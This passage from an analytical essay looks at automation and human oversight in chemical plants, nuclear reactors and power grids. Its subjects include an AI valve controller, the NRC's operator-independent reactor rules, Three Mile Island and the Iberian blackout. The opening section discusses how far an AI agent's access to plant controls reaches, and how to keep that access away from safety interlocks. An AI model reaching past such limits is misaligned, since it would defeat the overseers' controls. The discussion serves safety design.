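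When software can take many kinds of action, independence has to cover access as well. FKDPP at Yokkaichi stays within its authority because its only outputs are settings for two valves, so it cannot raise an alarm limit or switch off an interlock. An agent that investigates and corrects faults across a plant needs wider access, and a written instruction to leave the safety system alone is a much weaker barrier than having no connection to it. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. That suits a tool that gives advice, but an agent that acts needs some way in, and the owner has to make sure that this access reaches only the ordinary controls.

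Even a fully independent interlock catches only the failures its designers anticipated, so one designed before the AI was installed may miss failures the AI introduces. An AI could spoil a batch or wear out a pump without crossing any fixed limit on level, pressure or temperature. It could also keep each of several units within its own limits while sending one of them more material than it can safely handle. The agencies warn that adding AI to a control network "inevitably" creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and they ask owners to revise their safety procedures to cover these failures.

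The last layer may also move the danger elsewhere, as the relief valves did at Texas City, or fail to contain it, as the safety systems did at Toledo. In both cases the people on site then needed to work out what was happening, which neither a two-valve controller nor a fixed trip can do. Honeywell's agent is an attempt to automate some of that work, but the evidence from Ruwais is too thin to show whether it succeeded.

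Interlocks answer the worry best where shutting down is safe and not too costly, as it often is for a single distillation column. If an AI causes a trip, the owner loses some production, and engineers can find out why before anyone turns it back on. Frequent trips are more serious because each one leads to a start-up, when levels and temperatures are far from normal and operators have to work through a long procedure. The Yokkaichi results come from a column in steady production, and neither Borouge nor Honeywell has reported how its agent would handle a start-up.

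## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown, licensed operators and the new American rules

Operators can trip a distillation column and leave it alone, but a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it has stopped. In normal running, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases energy and more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them into the core ends this chain reaction within seconds. The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, however, and they go on decaying. A common approximation for the heat they give off is:

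P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, T is the number of seconds it had been running and t is the number of seconds since it stopped. After a run of three months, the heat is still about 1 per cent of full power an hour later and 0.4 per cent a day later. In a reactor that produces 2,772 megawatts of heat, 1 per cent is about 28 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing removes it. A reactor is therefore in a safe state only when the chain reaction has stopped and something is carrying the remaining heat away.

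At large American reactors, automatic systems begin both jobs in an accident, and the law also requires licensed people at the controls. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted rules that loosen the requirement for licensed operators for some new designs, and proposed others that go further.

### Voting to shut down

A reactor protection system works like the interlocks on a chemical plant, but with more duplication. It measures quantities such as the coolant's pressure and flow and the number of neutrons in the core. Many plants measure each quantity through four channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and power supply. A channel gives a trip signal when its reading passes a fixed limit. If two of the four channels give this signal, the system cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall in under their own weight.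 A power failure also releases the rods. The shutdown is an autonomous decision, and hardly anybody in the industry wants to return it to human operators.

The two-out-of-four rule balances the risk of missing an emergency against the risk of a needless shutdown. Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance, p, of missing a real emergency, and the channels fail independently. The system misses the emergency only if at least three channels fail, and the probability of that is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about four in a million. Suppose each channel also has a 1 per cent chance of giving a false signal in a given period. If one signal could trip the reactor, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 4 per cent. Requiring two signals reduces it to about 0.06 per cent.

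These figures would be much worse if a single fault could disable the whole system. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the channels correctly signalled for a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have cut the current stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 25 seconds later, and the rods fell. The manual signal worked because it opened the breakers through a second coil that the automatic signal did not use. The operator made up for a failure of the automatic protection, but engineers could have wired the automatic signal to the second coil too, and the NRC later required them to.

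### The first half-hour

Similar logic starts the emergency cooling pumps. Designers mostly chose not to leave this to operators, because an accident sets off many alarms at once and the same readings can fit several faults that need different responses. Operators know the plant and can often tell a real leak from a faulty gauge, but people under stress may settle on a wrong diagnosis and be slow to give it up.

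German design rules require the protection system to handle the accidents it covers without manual action for the first 30 minutes. The American manufacturer Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours without operators or an external power supply.

Operators may still act during that time. A 30-minute rule only ensures that the plant stays safe if they do nothing, so it protects against slow operators much more than against operators who act quickly and are mistaken.

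### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was close to full power at 4 a.m. when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally took heat from the reactor's high-pressure water coolant, so the coolant heated up and its pressure rose. Automatic systems then took two correct actions. A relief valve opened within seconds to let some coolant out, and the protection system dropped the control rods eight seconds into the accident.

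When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It meant only that the electrical signal to open the valve had ended. Coolant kept escaping for more than two hours.

After about two minutes, the low pressure started the high-pressure injection pumps, which began to replace the lost water. The operators were watching the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it to absorb changes in pressure. They had been trained not to let the tank fill, and the level was rising. They took a high level to mean that the whole system had plenty of water, and no instrument showed the level in the reactor vessel. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. Less than five minutes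 into the accident, the operators switched off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to a small fraction of its capacity.

The operators faced more than a hundred alarms in the first few minutes. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started automatically, but someone had left valves in their pipes closed, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. A sensor downstream of the relief valve showed high temperatures, which the operators attributed to a small leak they already knew about.

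The main coolant pumps then began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched them off, the last two after about 100 minutes, and the water soon fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 a.m. a supervisor from the next shift had the operators close a second valve behind the stuck one, which ended the leak. Injection stayed low for roughly another hour, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than from a chest X-ray.

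### Who was wrong, and why

If the operators had left the injection pumps running, the core would very probably have stayed covered. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Taken alone, that finding supports preventing people from intervening in safety systems.

But the commission also blamed people outside the control room. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the injection. Their reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned colleagues in writing that the same response could uncover the core in other circumstances,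 and proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent those instructions to Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

Since two crews made the same mistake, a third probably would have too. The crew at Three Mile Island had the authority to act and two hours to do so, but they did not know how much water was in the reactor, much as the board operator at Texas City did not know how much liquid was in his tower. An automatic controller that regulated the injection by the pressuriser level would also have cut the flow. The system that started the pumps did better because its designers had made it respond to low pressure, a more reliable sign of a leak than the level.

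The automatic systems also had gaps. None of them could detect that the relief valve had stuck or close the valve behind it, and a person did both two hours late. Engineers might have automated that step, but the NRC mainly improved what operators could see, by requiring plants to show the actual position of relief valves and to warn clearly when the core lacks cooling. It also told operators to keep the injection on until the coolant was well below boiling.

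The Three Mile Island accident is strong evidence against letting operators override a safety system because of one ambiguous reading. It is weaker evidence for removing the operators, because better instruments or a forwarded memo might have prevented the damage with the same people on duty. They readily cut back pumps that were working well, whereas some operators at Yokkaichi hesitated to switch off an AI that was also working well. At both sites, operators could stop the machine but had poor means of telling whether it was acting correctly.

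### A licensed person at the controls

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations sets the traditional conditions for running an American power reactor. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may work the controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a senior operator, who holds a higher licence, must be in the control room. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added minimum crew sizes. A plant with one operating reactor needs at least two operators and two senior operators on every shift.

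The same section prevents automatic load following, in which a reactor changes its output in response to an outside signal, such as one from the electricity grid. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) confirms that the existing rules do not permit it. Operators may change the power themselves when the grid needs it, so a person still decides on changes made for commercial reasons. A machine may therefore stop a large reactor without permission, but may not raise its power to meet customer demand. This difference makes sense as long as stopping is almost always the safer choice.

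Fixed crews suit a site with one or two large reactors but fit other arrangements badly. In 2021, after reviewing an analysis of the operators' work, the NRC accepted that three licensed operators could run up to twelve small reactors designed by NuScale from one control room.

The smallest reactors could also hardly stay in business if they had to pay a full crew. Radiant Industries' planned Kaleidos reactor, for example, would produce 1 megawatt of electricity. If it ran all year and sold its power at 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, it would earn about 876,000 dollars. Four licensed people on every shift would mean employing about twenty, who would cost 3 million dollars a year at 150,000 dollars each. The price and the salary are assumptions, but even if the power sold for several times as much, the crew would use up most of the revenue.

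Large reactors can spread the cost of a crew over a thousand times as much power, and there is less sign that their staffing will change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite many of its reactor licensing rules in a document of more than 550 pages. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 key provisions, none of which concerns operator staffing.

### Part 53: a safety case without human action

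The NRC affirmed a new set of rules, Part 53, on 25 March 2026. Part 53 is voluntary, so developers can still apply under the older rules. According to the lawyer Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, it gives a central role to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of different combinations of failures.

Part 53 bases operators' qualifications on what the plant needs them to do. The owner of what the NRC (2026) calls a self-reliant mitigation facility must show that the plant would meet its safety limits in the accidents analysed without any human action. If the owner cannot show this, the plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility and needs operators with individual licences.

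A self-reliant plant may use generally licensed reactor operators. A general licence covers everyone who holds the job and has qualified through the owner's training and examinations, so operators don't apply to the NRC individually. Part 53 also allows owners to propose a crew size based on an analysis of the work, and it permits automatic load following with suitable safeguards.

Designers can remove the need for human action by adding more automatic equipment, as they did with emergency pumps, or by choosing materials and dimensions that make the reactor stop and cool by itself. The second approach is called passive or inherent safety. In many designs, for example, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which weakens the chain reaction.

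Engineers tested this idea in April 1986 at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho that used liquid sodium as its coolant. With the reactor at full power, they disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps. The core heated up and expanded, which let more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction died away. Later that day they blocked the removal of heat from the plant, with a similar result. Neither test damaged the reactor or required an operator or computer to work out what was wrong.

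Smaller reactors lose their remaining heat more easily. If two reactors have the same shape and produce the same heat per litre, one that is a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface, so it has ten times as much surface for each unit of heat. An hour after shutdown, a 10-megawatt (thermal) reactor gives off only about 100 kilowatts, which its walls may be able to pass to the surrounding air or ground. A reactor the size of Three Mile Island's still gives off 28 megawatts, which is too much to lose that way.

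### Part 57: microreactors and remote operation

On 1 May 2026 the NRC published a further set of proposed rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and an accident must not give anyone at the site boundary a dose of more than 1 rem, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. An NRC official quoted in Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* compared the risk to that of today's research and test reactors, some of which are on university campuses.

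Part 57 would divide plants much as Part 53 does. An operator-independent facility, whose design shows that it can stay within the 1-rem limit without any action by operators, could use generally licensed operators. An operator-dependent facility would still need operators licensed individually by the NRC. Because the NRC expects generally licensed operators to have no part in the plant's safety functions, it would relax their requirements. They would not need a medical examination, and the plant would not need a full simulator. The NRC would approve the examination programme and inspect the training but would not run the examinations itself.

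| | Section 50.54 | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Proposed Part 57, operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work the controls | Individually licensed operators | Generally licensed operators | Generally licensed operators |
| Crew | Fixed minimum | Set by analysis | Set by analysis, with NRC approval |
| Automatic load following | Not permitted | Permitted with safeguards | Permitted with safeguards |

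Under Part 57, the safeguards for load following could be automatic controls, automatic protection, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in at once. An owner who chose one of the automatic options could let the grid's signals change the reactor's power with nobody supervising.

The proposal does not require anyone to be at the site, either. Devanney, a blogger who is often critical of the NRC, writes in the commentary *Part 57* that remote operation "is not automatically outlawed" and that a plant could in theory have no staff on site if the NRC approved. The NRC's own text provides for such facilities. Staff at a plant notice theft as well as operate the plant. Facilities without staff on site that used fuel with higher than usual enrichment would have to take a physical inventory of it at least every six months, instead of every twelve, to check that none was missing.

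The NRC has not settled how remote and autonomous operation should work and, according to National Law Review, has asked for comments on the subject. The proposal would still require every plant to give operators a way to shut the reactor down immediately by hand. Licensed people would still operate the controls, and displays would have to show the state of the safety systems, possible damage to the core and any leak of radioactivity. Several of these display requirements come directly from changes the NRC made after Three Mile Island.

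An executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule. It appears to have missed that date. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC finalised a different rule during the autumn, on the reuse of government test data, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations to follow from the order. On the day of the deadline it published two notices, one on guidance for reactors that other departments had already authorised and one on a fuel facility for Radiant. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports both notices but does not mention a final Part 57. The provisions on operators may therefore still change.

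### What could still go wrong

Operators may still endanger a plant that can stay safe without them. For the first few hours, Three Mile Island hardly needed its operators, since the injection pumps would have kept the core covered, but their intervention made the accident severe. The NRC recognises this problem in one part of its proposal. It would apply the post-1979 standard for control room design wherever operators must act to keep doses within the limit, and also wherever a plausible mistake by operators or maintenance staff could push doses above it. But the definition of an operator-independent facility refers only to the first condition. A sound safety case would have to show that the reactor stays safe both when people do nothing and when they take the wrong action.

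Events that the safety case did not foresee are harder to deal with. The NRC says it "cannot predict every possible scenario", so it would let generally licensed operators depart from the plant's licence in an emergency to protect the public, as senior operators can at large reactors. Part 57 would thus give a very demanding decision to people who are less rigorously licensed and have had little to do at their plants. The NRC expects that at some plants very long periods may pass before anyone needs to adjust the chain reaction by hand. It would require owners to have a programme for keeping operators proficient, but would let the owners decide much of its content. Deskilling is a serious risk in such a job, although the small amount of fuel limits the harm that a poor decision could do.

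Errors in the factory may become more important than errors in the control room. Some passive devices sit deep inside the reactor. The NRC gives the example of a link that melts at a certain temperature and triggers a safety mechanism. Nobody may be able to inspect or test it once the reactor is assembled, so a worker who fits it wrongly could leave a fault that stays hidden until an accident. The NRC responds by extending drug and alcohol testing and other fitness-for-duty checks to the people who assemble the reactor. These checks help with impaired workers, but the plant still depends on quality control to catch mistakes by unimpaired ones.

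Under the old rules, an alert operator might still notice that something was wrong if the safety analysis contained a mistake. Without such an operator, more depends on the NRC engineers who review the analysis before the plant opens. The agency hopes to issue operating licences under Part 57 within six to twelve months of accepting an application. FedScoop reports that the agency has also been losing staff, and that one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". Critics of the rule on test data feared that it would weaken independent oversight. The NRC replied that it would continue to review every application independently, but this procedural commitment does not replace the experience of the people who have left.

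### Physics, automation and AI

The NRC bases the new rules' lighter requirements mainly on the low consequences of an accident and the reduced role of people in preventing one, rather than on trust in computers to run reactors. It describes the reactors concerned as often having inherent and passive safety features. At a reactor like EBR-II, the design removes the need for decisions that operators would otherwise have to make in an accident, so those decisions do not pass to a machine.

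The NRC expects that conventional automation of safety and security systems may allow some owners to cut staff to between 10 and 40 per cent of the number at a large reactor. It also warns that small crews bring more solitary work, less teamwork and fewer checks by colleagues. Where operators at the controls are alone or too busy to monitor one another's fitness for work, the NRC would require someone elsewhere to observe them by live video. At a largely automated reactor, that person would supervise the operator rather than the reactor.

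The wording might also leave room for AI. A plant counts as operator-independent if no operator has to act, whatever the reason, so on that definition alone, software that took every necessary action would qualify just as a core that cools itself would. The importance of the software would then depend on how the applicant analyzes accidents. According to National Law Review, applicants may assume a conservative worst case, called the maximum hypothetical accident, or use a maximum credible accident, which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. If the dose stays below 1 rem even in the maximum hypothetical accident, the quality of the control software has little effect on public safety. An applicant using the maximum credible accident might argue that good software makes certain accidents too unlikely to count. The NRC would then have to judge how often that software fails in conditions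 that almost never occur. A developer with a passively safe core can avoid that argument by measuring how the core behaves when the pumps stop.

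## Power grids: a blackout that outran the operators and one they did not see coming

The designers of large reactors chose to keep operators out of the first half-hour of an accident. Grid engineers often have no such choice, because some failures are over before an operator could make sense of the first alarm. Spain and Portugal lost power this way on 28 April 2025. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour to prevent the collapse, but they did not know anything was wrong.

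### Relays, governors and operators

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In Europe the generators in conventional power stations turn in step and produce alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If one large station fails, the others make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. It falls at first at this rate:

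df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the combined rating of the machines still connected. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which their rotational energy could supply power at that rating. Suppose a grid loses 3 gigawatts (GW), and the machines still connected are rated at 30 GW with an H of 4 seconds. The frequency falls by 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.6 Hz a second. If nothing responded, it would take 1.6 seconds to reach 49 Hz, the level at which European grids start to disconnect customers.

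Different parts of the grid respond at different speeds. Protective relays, the grid's interlocks, often act within a tenth of a second, opening a circuit breaker when a quantity such as current or voltage passes a fixed limit. Governors on the generators sense the frequency and adjust output within seconds. Over the next few minutes, a central computer sends new targets to selected power stations to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. Operators work over minutes and hours, calling up extra plants, changing exports and switching lines in and out of service.

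The argument from speed applies when harm becomes irreversible before a person can perceive the first detectable sign of trouble, decide what to do and do it. Nobody can then be in the loop or usefully on it. The only choice is between an automatic response and none, and requiring an operator's approval amounts to choosing none.

This argument is sound, but it does not show that the automatic response is the right one, and a wrong response can be worse than none. The conclusion also depends on how much time operators have between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Engineers can sometimes give them enough time with better instruments, which reveal trouble earlier, and wider safety margins, which delay the harm.

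### The half-hour before the Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid companies, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the experts came from grid companies and regulators, and the chairs came from two companies unaffected by the blackout. One member worked for Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026 and left the question of liability to the national authorities.

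The 2025 Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessively high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much as before but produces about the same amount, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

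Operators in Spain could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Conventional generators could also lower it, automatically and continuously. Most of Spain's wind and solar plants could not, because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Only ten conventional plants were providing voltage control that day, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. Few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants stood, and reactive power is hard to send over long distances.

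At 12:03 p.m. the voltage, frequency and power flows in Spain and Portugal began to swing. Investigators later traced this first episode, which lasted about five minutes, to the controls of a renewable plant. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which generators in Iberia sped up and slowed down against those in eastern Europe. Such swings can grow until parts of a grid fall out of sync, so the operators reconnected ten transmission lines and cut exports to France. They also disconnected some of the shunt reactors to raise the voltage, which dipped during the swings, and set a direct-current link to France to export a constant amount of power.

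These measures came from a protocol that the Spanish and French companies share. They worked, but they also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kilovolts (kV), within the normal European range, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The operators had also ordered another conventional plant to connect, but it was not ready in time.

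Calling this an error would be unfair, because the operators dealt with the danger they could see and the voltage remained within its limits. However, pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) notes that they had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators were supplying. The operators at Three Mile Island had also lacked the measurement they most needed.

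### Eighty-four seconds

The cascade then went from the first rise in voltage to complete separation from Europe in less than a minute and a half. The times below come from Bialek, Power Magazine and the panel's slides (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) over the next 48 seconds |
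| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, and 355 MW of generation goes with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
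| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |

Every loss of generation made the next one more likely. When a solar plant went offline, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the shunt reactor capacity in Spain was in use. Connecting the rest might have held the voltage down, but operators had to decide on each connection and make it by hand, and the panel found they did not have time. An operator who reacted to the first rise would have had 57 seconds before the transformer near Granada disconnected. The grid began to lose synchronism three seconds after the losses near Badajoz, too soon for any human response to help.

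The operators had so little time partly because of earlier decisions. Bialek writes that about half of France's shunt reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, found that automatic switching was not widespread in Spain, although high voltage had been a persistent problem there and had often disconnected plants and customers. Red Eléctrica and the regulator therefore had warning signs well before that morning, and plenty of time to install a faster response.

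Red Eléctrica (2025) said in its own report that the reactors had worked correctly, and that fixed devices like these could not make up for generators that failed to control the voltage as the rules required. This defence has some merit, since several conventional plants absorbed less than 75 per cent of the reactive power asked of them, and Spanish rules imposed no penalty for this. But the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and automatic switching would have made some of the existing reserves usable.

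### Protections that fed the cascade

Most of the machines involved in the collapse were simple devices that followed fixed rules, and many operated as their owners had set them.

Overvoltage protection disconnects a plant before high voltage can damage it. Disconnection is a safe state for a solar plant, but it pushes a grid that depends on that plant to absorb reactive power closer to failure, and the grid as a whole has no safe state except a blackout. Some owners had made matters worse by choosing limits below those that the rules allowed, or by leaving out the short delay that lets a brief spike pass. The voltage on the Spanish transmission grid stayed below its legal maximum of 435 kV until 12:33:18, yet plants were already disconnecting. The panel could not establish why most of the last 928 MW went offline, and several other disconnections remained unexplained because fault records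 were missing.

Spain's rules had also left very little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which some plants could disconnect. Elsewhere in Europe the 400 kV grid runs at up to 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times, and required some plants to stay connected only up to 435 kV. A wider margin would have given operators and automatic devices more time to respond.

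Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls too low, started at 12:33:19. It worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. It made the overvoltage worse because the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. According to Bialek, however, the investigation found that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

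Other protective relays worked well. Those on the lines to France detected that the two sides had fallen out of step and opened the lines, which kept the disturbance out of the rest of Europe. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW help to control the voltage, and Bialek writes that the country had no voltage problem until Spain pulled it down. This comparison fits the simulations, but it is only suggestive because the two grids differ in other ways.

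The blackout therefore supports automatic voltage control and counts against letting plants disconnect automatically without accounting for the grid. Both are autonomous decisions, so a general argument for or against autonomy would not distinguish between them.

### What the panel wants automated

The panel's recommendations would move several decisions from people to machines. Power Magazine lists automatic control of shunt reactors, generators that respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor, and emergency schemes that react to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency. The panel also wants Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit and grid companies to check the protection settings at power plants.

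Its other recommendations would help the operators who remain. Grid companies should monitor their reactive power reserves in real time, detect swings earlier and train together for emergencies. The recommendations are not binding, although national regulators can impose them.

Spain has begun using wind and solar plants to control voltage. By late October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 GW of renewable capacity for this service (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). That was 46 per cent of the 32.5 GW that could provide it, and 5 GW more than three months earlier. These plants adjust their reactive power as the voltage changes, without an operator approving each adjustment.

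In May 2026 Red Eléctrica also proposed giving its operators the power to order the immediate disconnection of any installation that endangers the grid. The control centres of power plants and large consumers should, under the proposal, be able to carry out such an order in less than a minute. El Día's *Red Eléctrica pide al Gobierno más poder para desconectar de urgencia plantas* (2026) reports that many of them lack the remote controls to do so.

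A minute is fast for a chain of people and control rooms, but it would have been too slow for the cascade. If operators had given an order when the transformer near Granada disconnected, the control centre could have met the new standard and still acted after the last link to France had disconnected. The same authority to disconnect plants could have been useful earlier. The first swing lasted five minutes and began at a single plant, so an operator who could identify that plant would have had time to disconnect it. But disconnecting a plant that is absorbing reactive power raises the voltage, so operators would need to know the order's other effects.

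### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The North American blackout began slowly. A joint American and Canadian task force found in 2004 that the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had stopped working at 2:14 p.m. without alerting the operators. They were used to the software flagging anything unusual, and for more than an hour they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing unusual had happened.

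At 3:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and disconnected. Another line did the same at 3:32 and a third at 3:41. None was carrying more than its rated load, but FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Each loss sent more power through the remaining lines, including smaller ones that soon began to fail.

A neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy's operators at 2:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but they did not take the call as a sign that their own alarms had failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had gone down and restarted it at 3:08, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The regional organisation that should have provided backup monitoring also lacked information, because one of its analysts had corrected a fault in the software that estimates the state of the grid and then forgotten to turn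 the software's automatic mode back on.

The task force estimated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 p.m. At 4:05:57, heavy load and low voltage on another major line caused a relay to falsely detect a short circuit and disconnect the line. The failures then spread through eight American states and Ontario in about seven minutes, and some 50 million people lost power.

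Until that relay acted, the speed argument did not apply, because the operators had an hour to respond. They also had the authority and equipment, but no reliable picture of the grid. This is a reason not to rely on a person merely because there is time for one to act. It is weak evidence that operators would have failed with working alarms, since nobody could have responded well to line failures they did not know about.

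Better automation and better information would each have helped. Devices that cut off demand when the local voltage falls too low would have worked without the alarm software, but FirstEnergy had not installed them in the area. They might also have acted when an operator might hesitate. An operator who blacks out part of Cleveland to save the rest of the region has to justify a certain loss by pointing to a disaster that did not happen, and one who has just lost confidence in the instruments may well wait for more evidence. A relay trips at its set limit without this delay, which is an advantage as long as the engineers chose that limit well.

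### Starting again from nothing

People did most of the work of restoring power in both cases. Most power stations need electricity to start, so restoration after a complete blackout begins with a few that can start without it, often hydroelectric ones. Operators connect some customers to the first station, add a second station, then more customers, keeping supply and demand equal at every step. Each restored area is fragile, and operators must match its frequency to its neighbour's before joining the two.

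In Spain, several attempts to do this failed, including those in Galicia, Levante and Andalucía, and operators restored power to those regions from neighbouring ones. Connections from France and Morocco also helped. Voice communications failed at some power plants and distribution companies, and solar plants that nobody could control disrupted the small areas that were already running again. Portugal restored its grid shortly after midnight, and Spain did so at about 4 a.m.

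In a report of 30 September 2026, Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, judged the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some of the stations in the restoration plan were unavailable on the day, so operators had to use others.

Part of New York State, including large hydroelectric stations, kept power during the 2003 blackout, and operators used it to restore much of New York and Ontario. Some areas of the United States still went without power for up to four days, and Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

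Restoration supports the claim that people bring flexibility better than most tasks do. When stations named in the plan did not work, people found others. They also had hours to think, make calls and try again after a mistake. But nobody has compared them with a machine in the same position, and some of the improvisation was necessary only because people had not tested the plan. The panel wants realistic tests at least every three years, and voice links that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. An automatic restoration system would need working communications as much as people do.

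### Choosing in advance who loses power

Under European rules, load shedding begins at 49 Hz and continues in steps down to 48 Hz, by which point it may have disconnected nearly half of all demand. At each step, substation relays open breakers when the frequency falls to a set value, with no information about whether the circuit supplies a factory or a block of flats. Months or years earlier, engineers at the grid and distribution companies decided which circuits each step would disconnect. They can give special treatment to some circuits, such as one that supplies a hospital.

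Load shedding is therefore an autonomous decision that carries out a human choice about who should lose power. Pöhler and colleagues argue that people should not fully delegate choices involving values, and load shedding largely meets that condition, although no person takes part when the power is cut. The people who choose beforehand have time to consult others and explain their reasons, which an operator with two seconds to act would not. Assigning circuits beforehand is the kind of early control that McDermid describes.

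Deciding in advance which circuits to disconnect has drawbacks. The list can go out of date while the relays keep following it. If a circuit's customers use 10 MW but have since added solar generation that produces 12 MW at midday, disconnecting the circuit takes 2 MW away from a grid that is already short of power. The panel wants schemes that recognise such circuits and leave them connected. An advance decision also covers only the emergencies that planners imagined. The planned disconnections did not suit an overvoltage in Spain, and ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes an area that broke away from the grid with such a large imbalance that load shedding could not prevent an immediate collapse.

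The panel also recommends adaptive schemes, which take current conditions into account when selecting what to disconnect. These should make better selections than a fixed list, but they would make it harder for the people who approved the scheme to say beforehand who will lose power. Approvers can still foresee how a scheme will behave if its only adjustment is to skip circuits that are exporting electricity. If software weighed the harm to different districts by its own estimates, much of the value judgement would pass to the machine. The ethical objections to that are stronger where lives depend directly on the allocation, as they do with ambulances.

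Large industrial customers in Spain can agree in advance to be disconnected in return for payment. Red Eléctrica disconnected them eight times between 2022 and July 2026, including three times in 2026, according to Economía Digital's *Red Eléctrica ha desconectado a la gran industria ocho veces desde 2022* (2026). It buys this service by auction and scheduled the next auction for 26 November, seeking about 20 per cent more of the service for 2027, as Economía Digital's *Red Eléctrica se protege con un 20% más de parones* (2026) reports. Unlike these companies, which know the terms and chose to accept them, households on a load-shedding circuit have usually had no say, and most probably do not know which disconnection step they belong to.

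Decisions made in advance should in principle leave no responsibility gap, because somebody chose every setting. But responsibility for the Iberian blackout is spread across thousands of settings at many companies and the rules that allowed them. In April 2026 the CNMC opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies, and Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

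### AI in the grid control room

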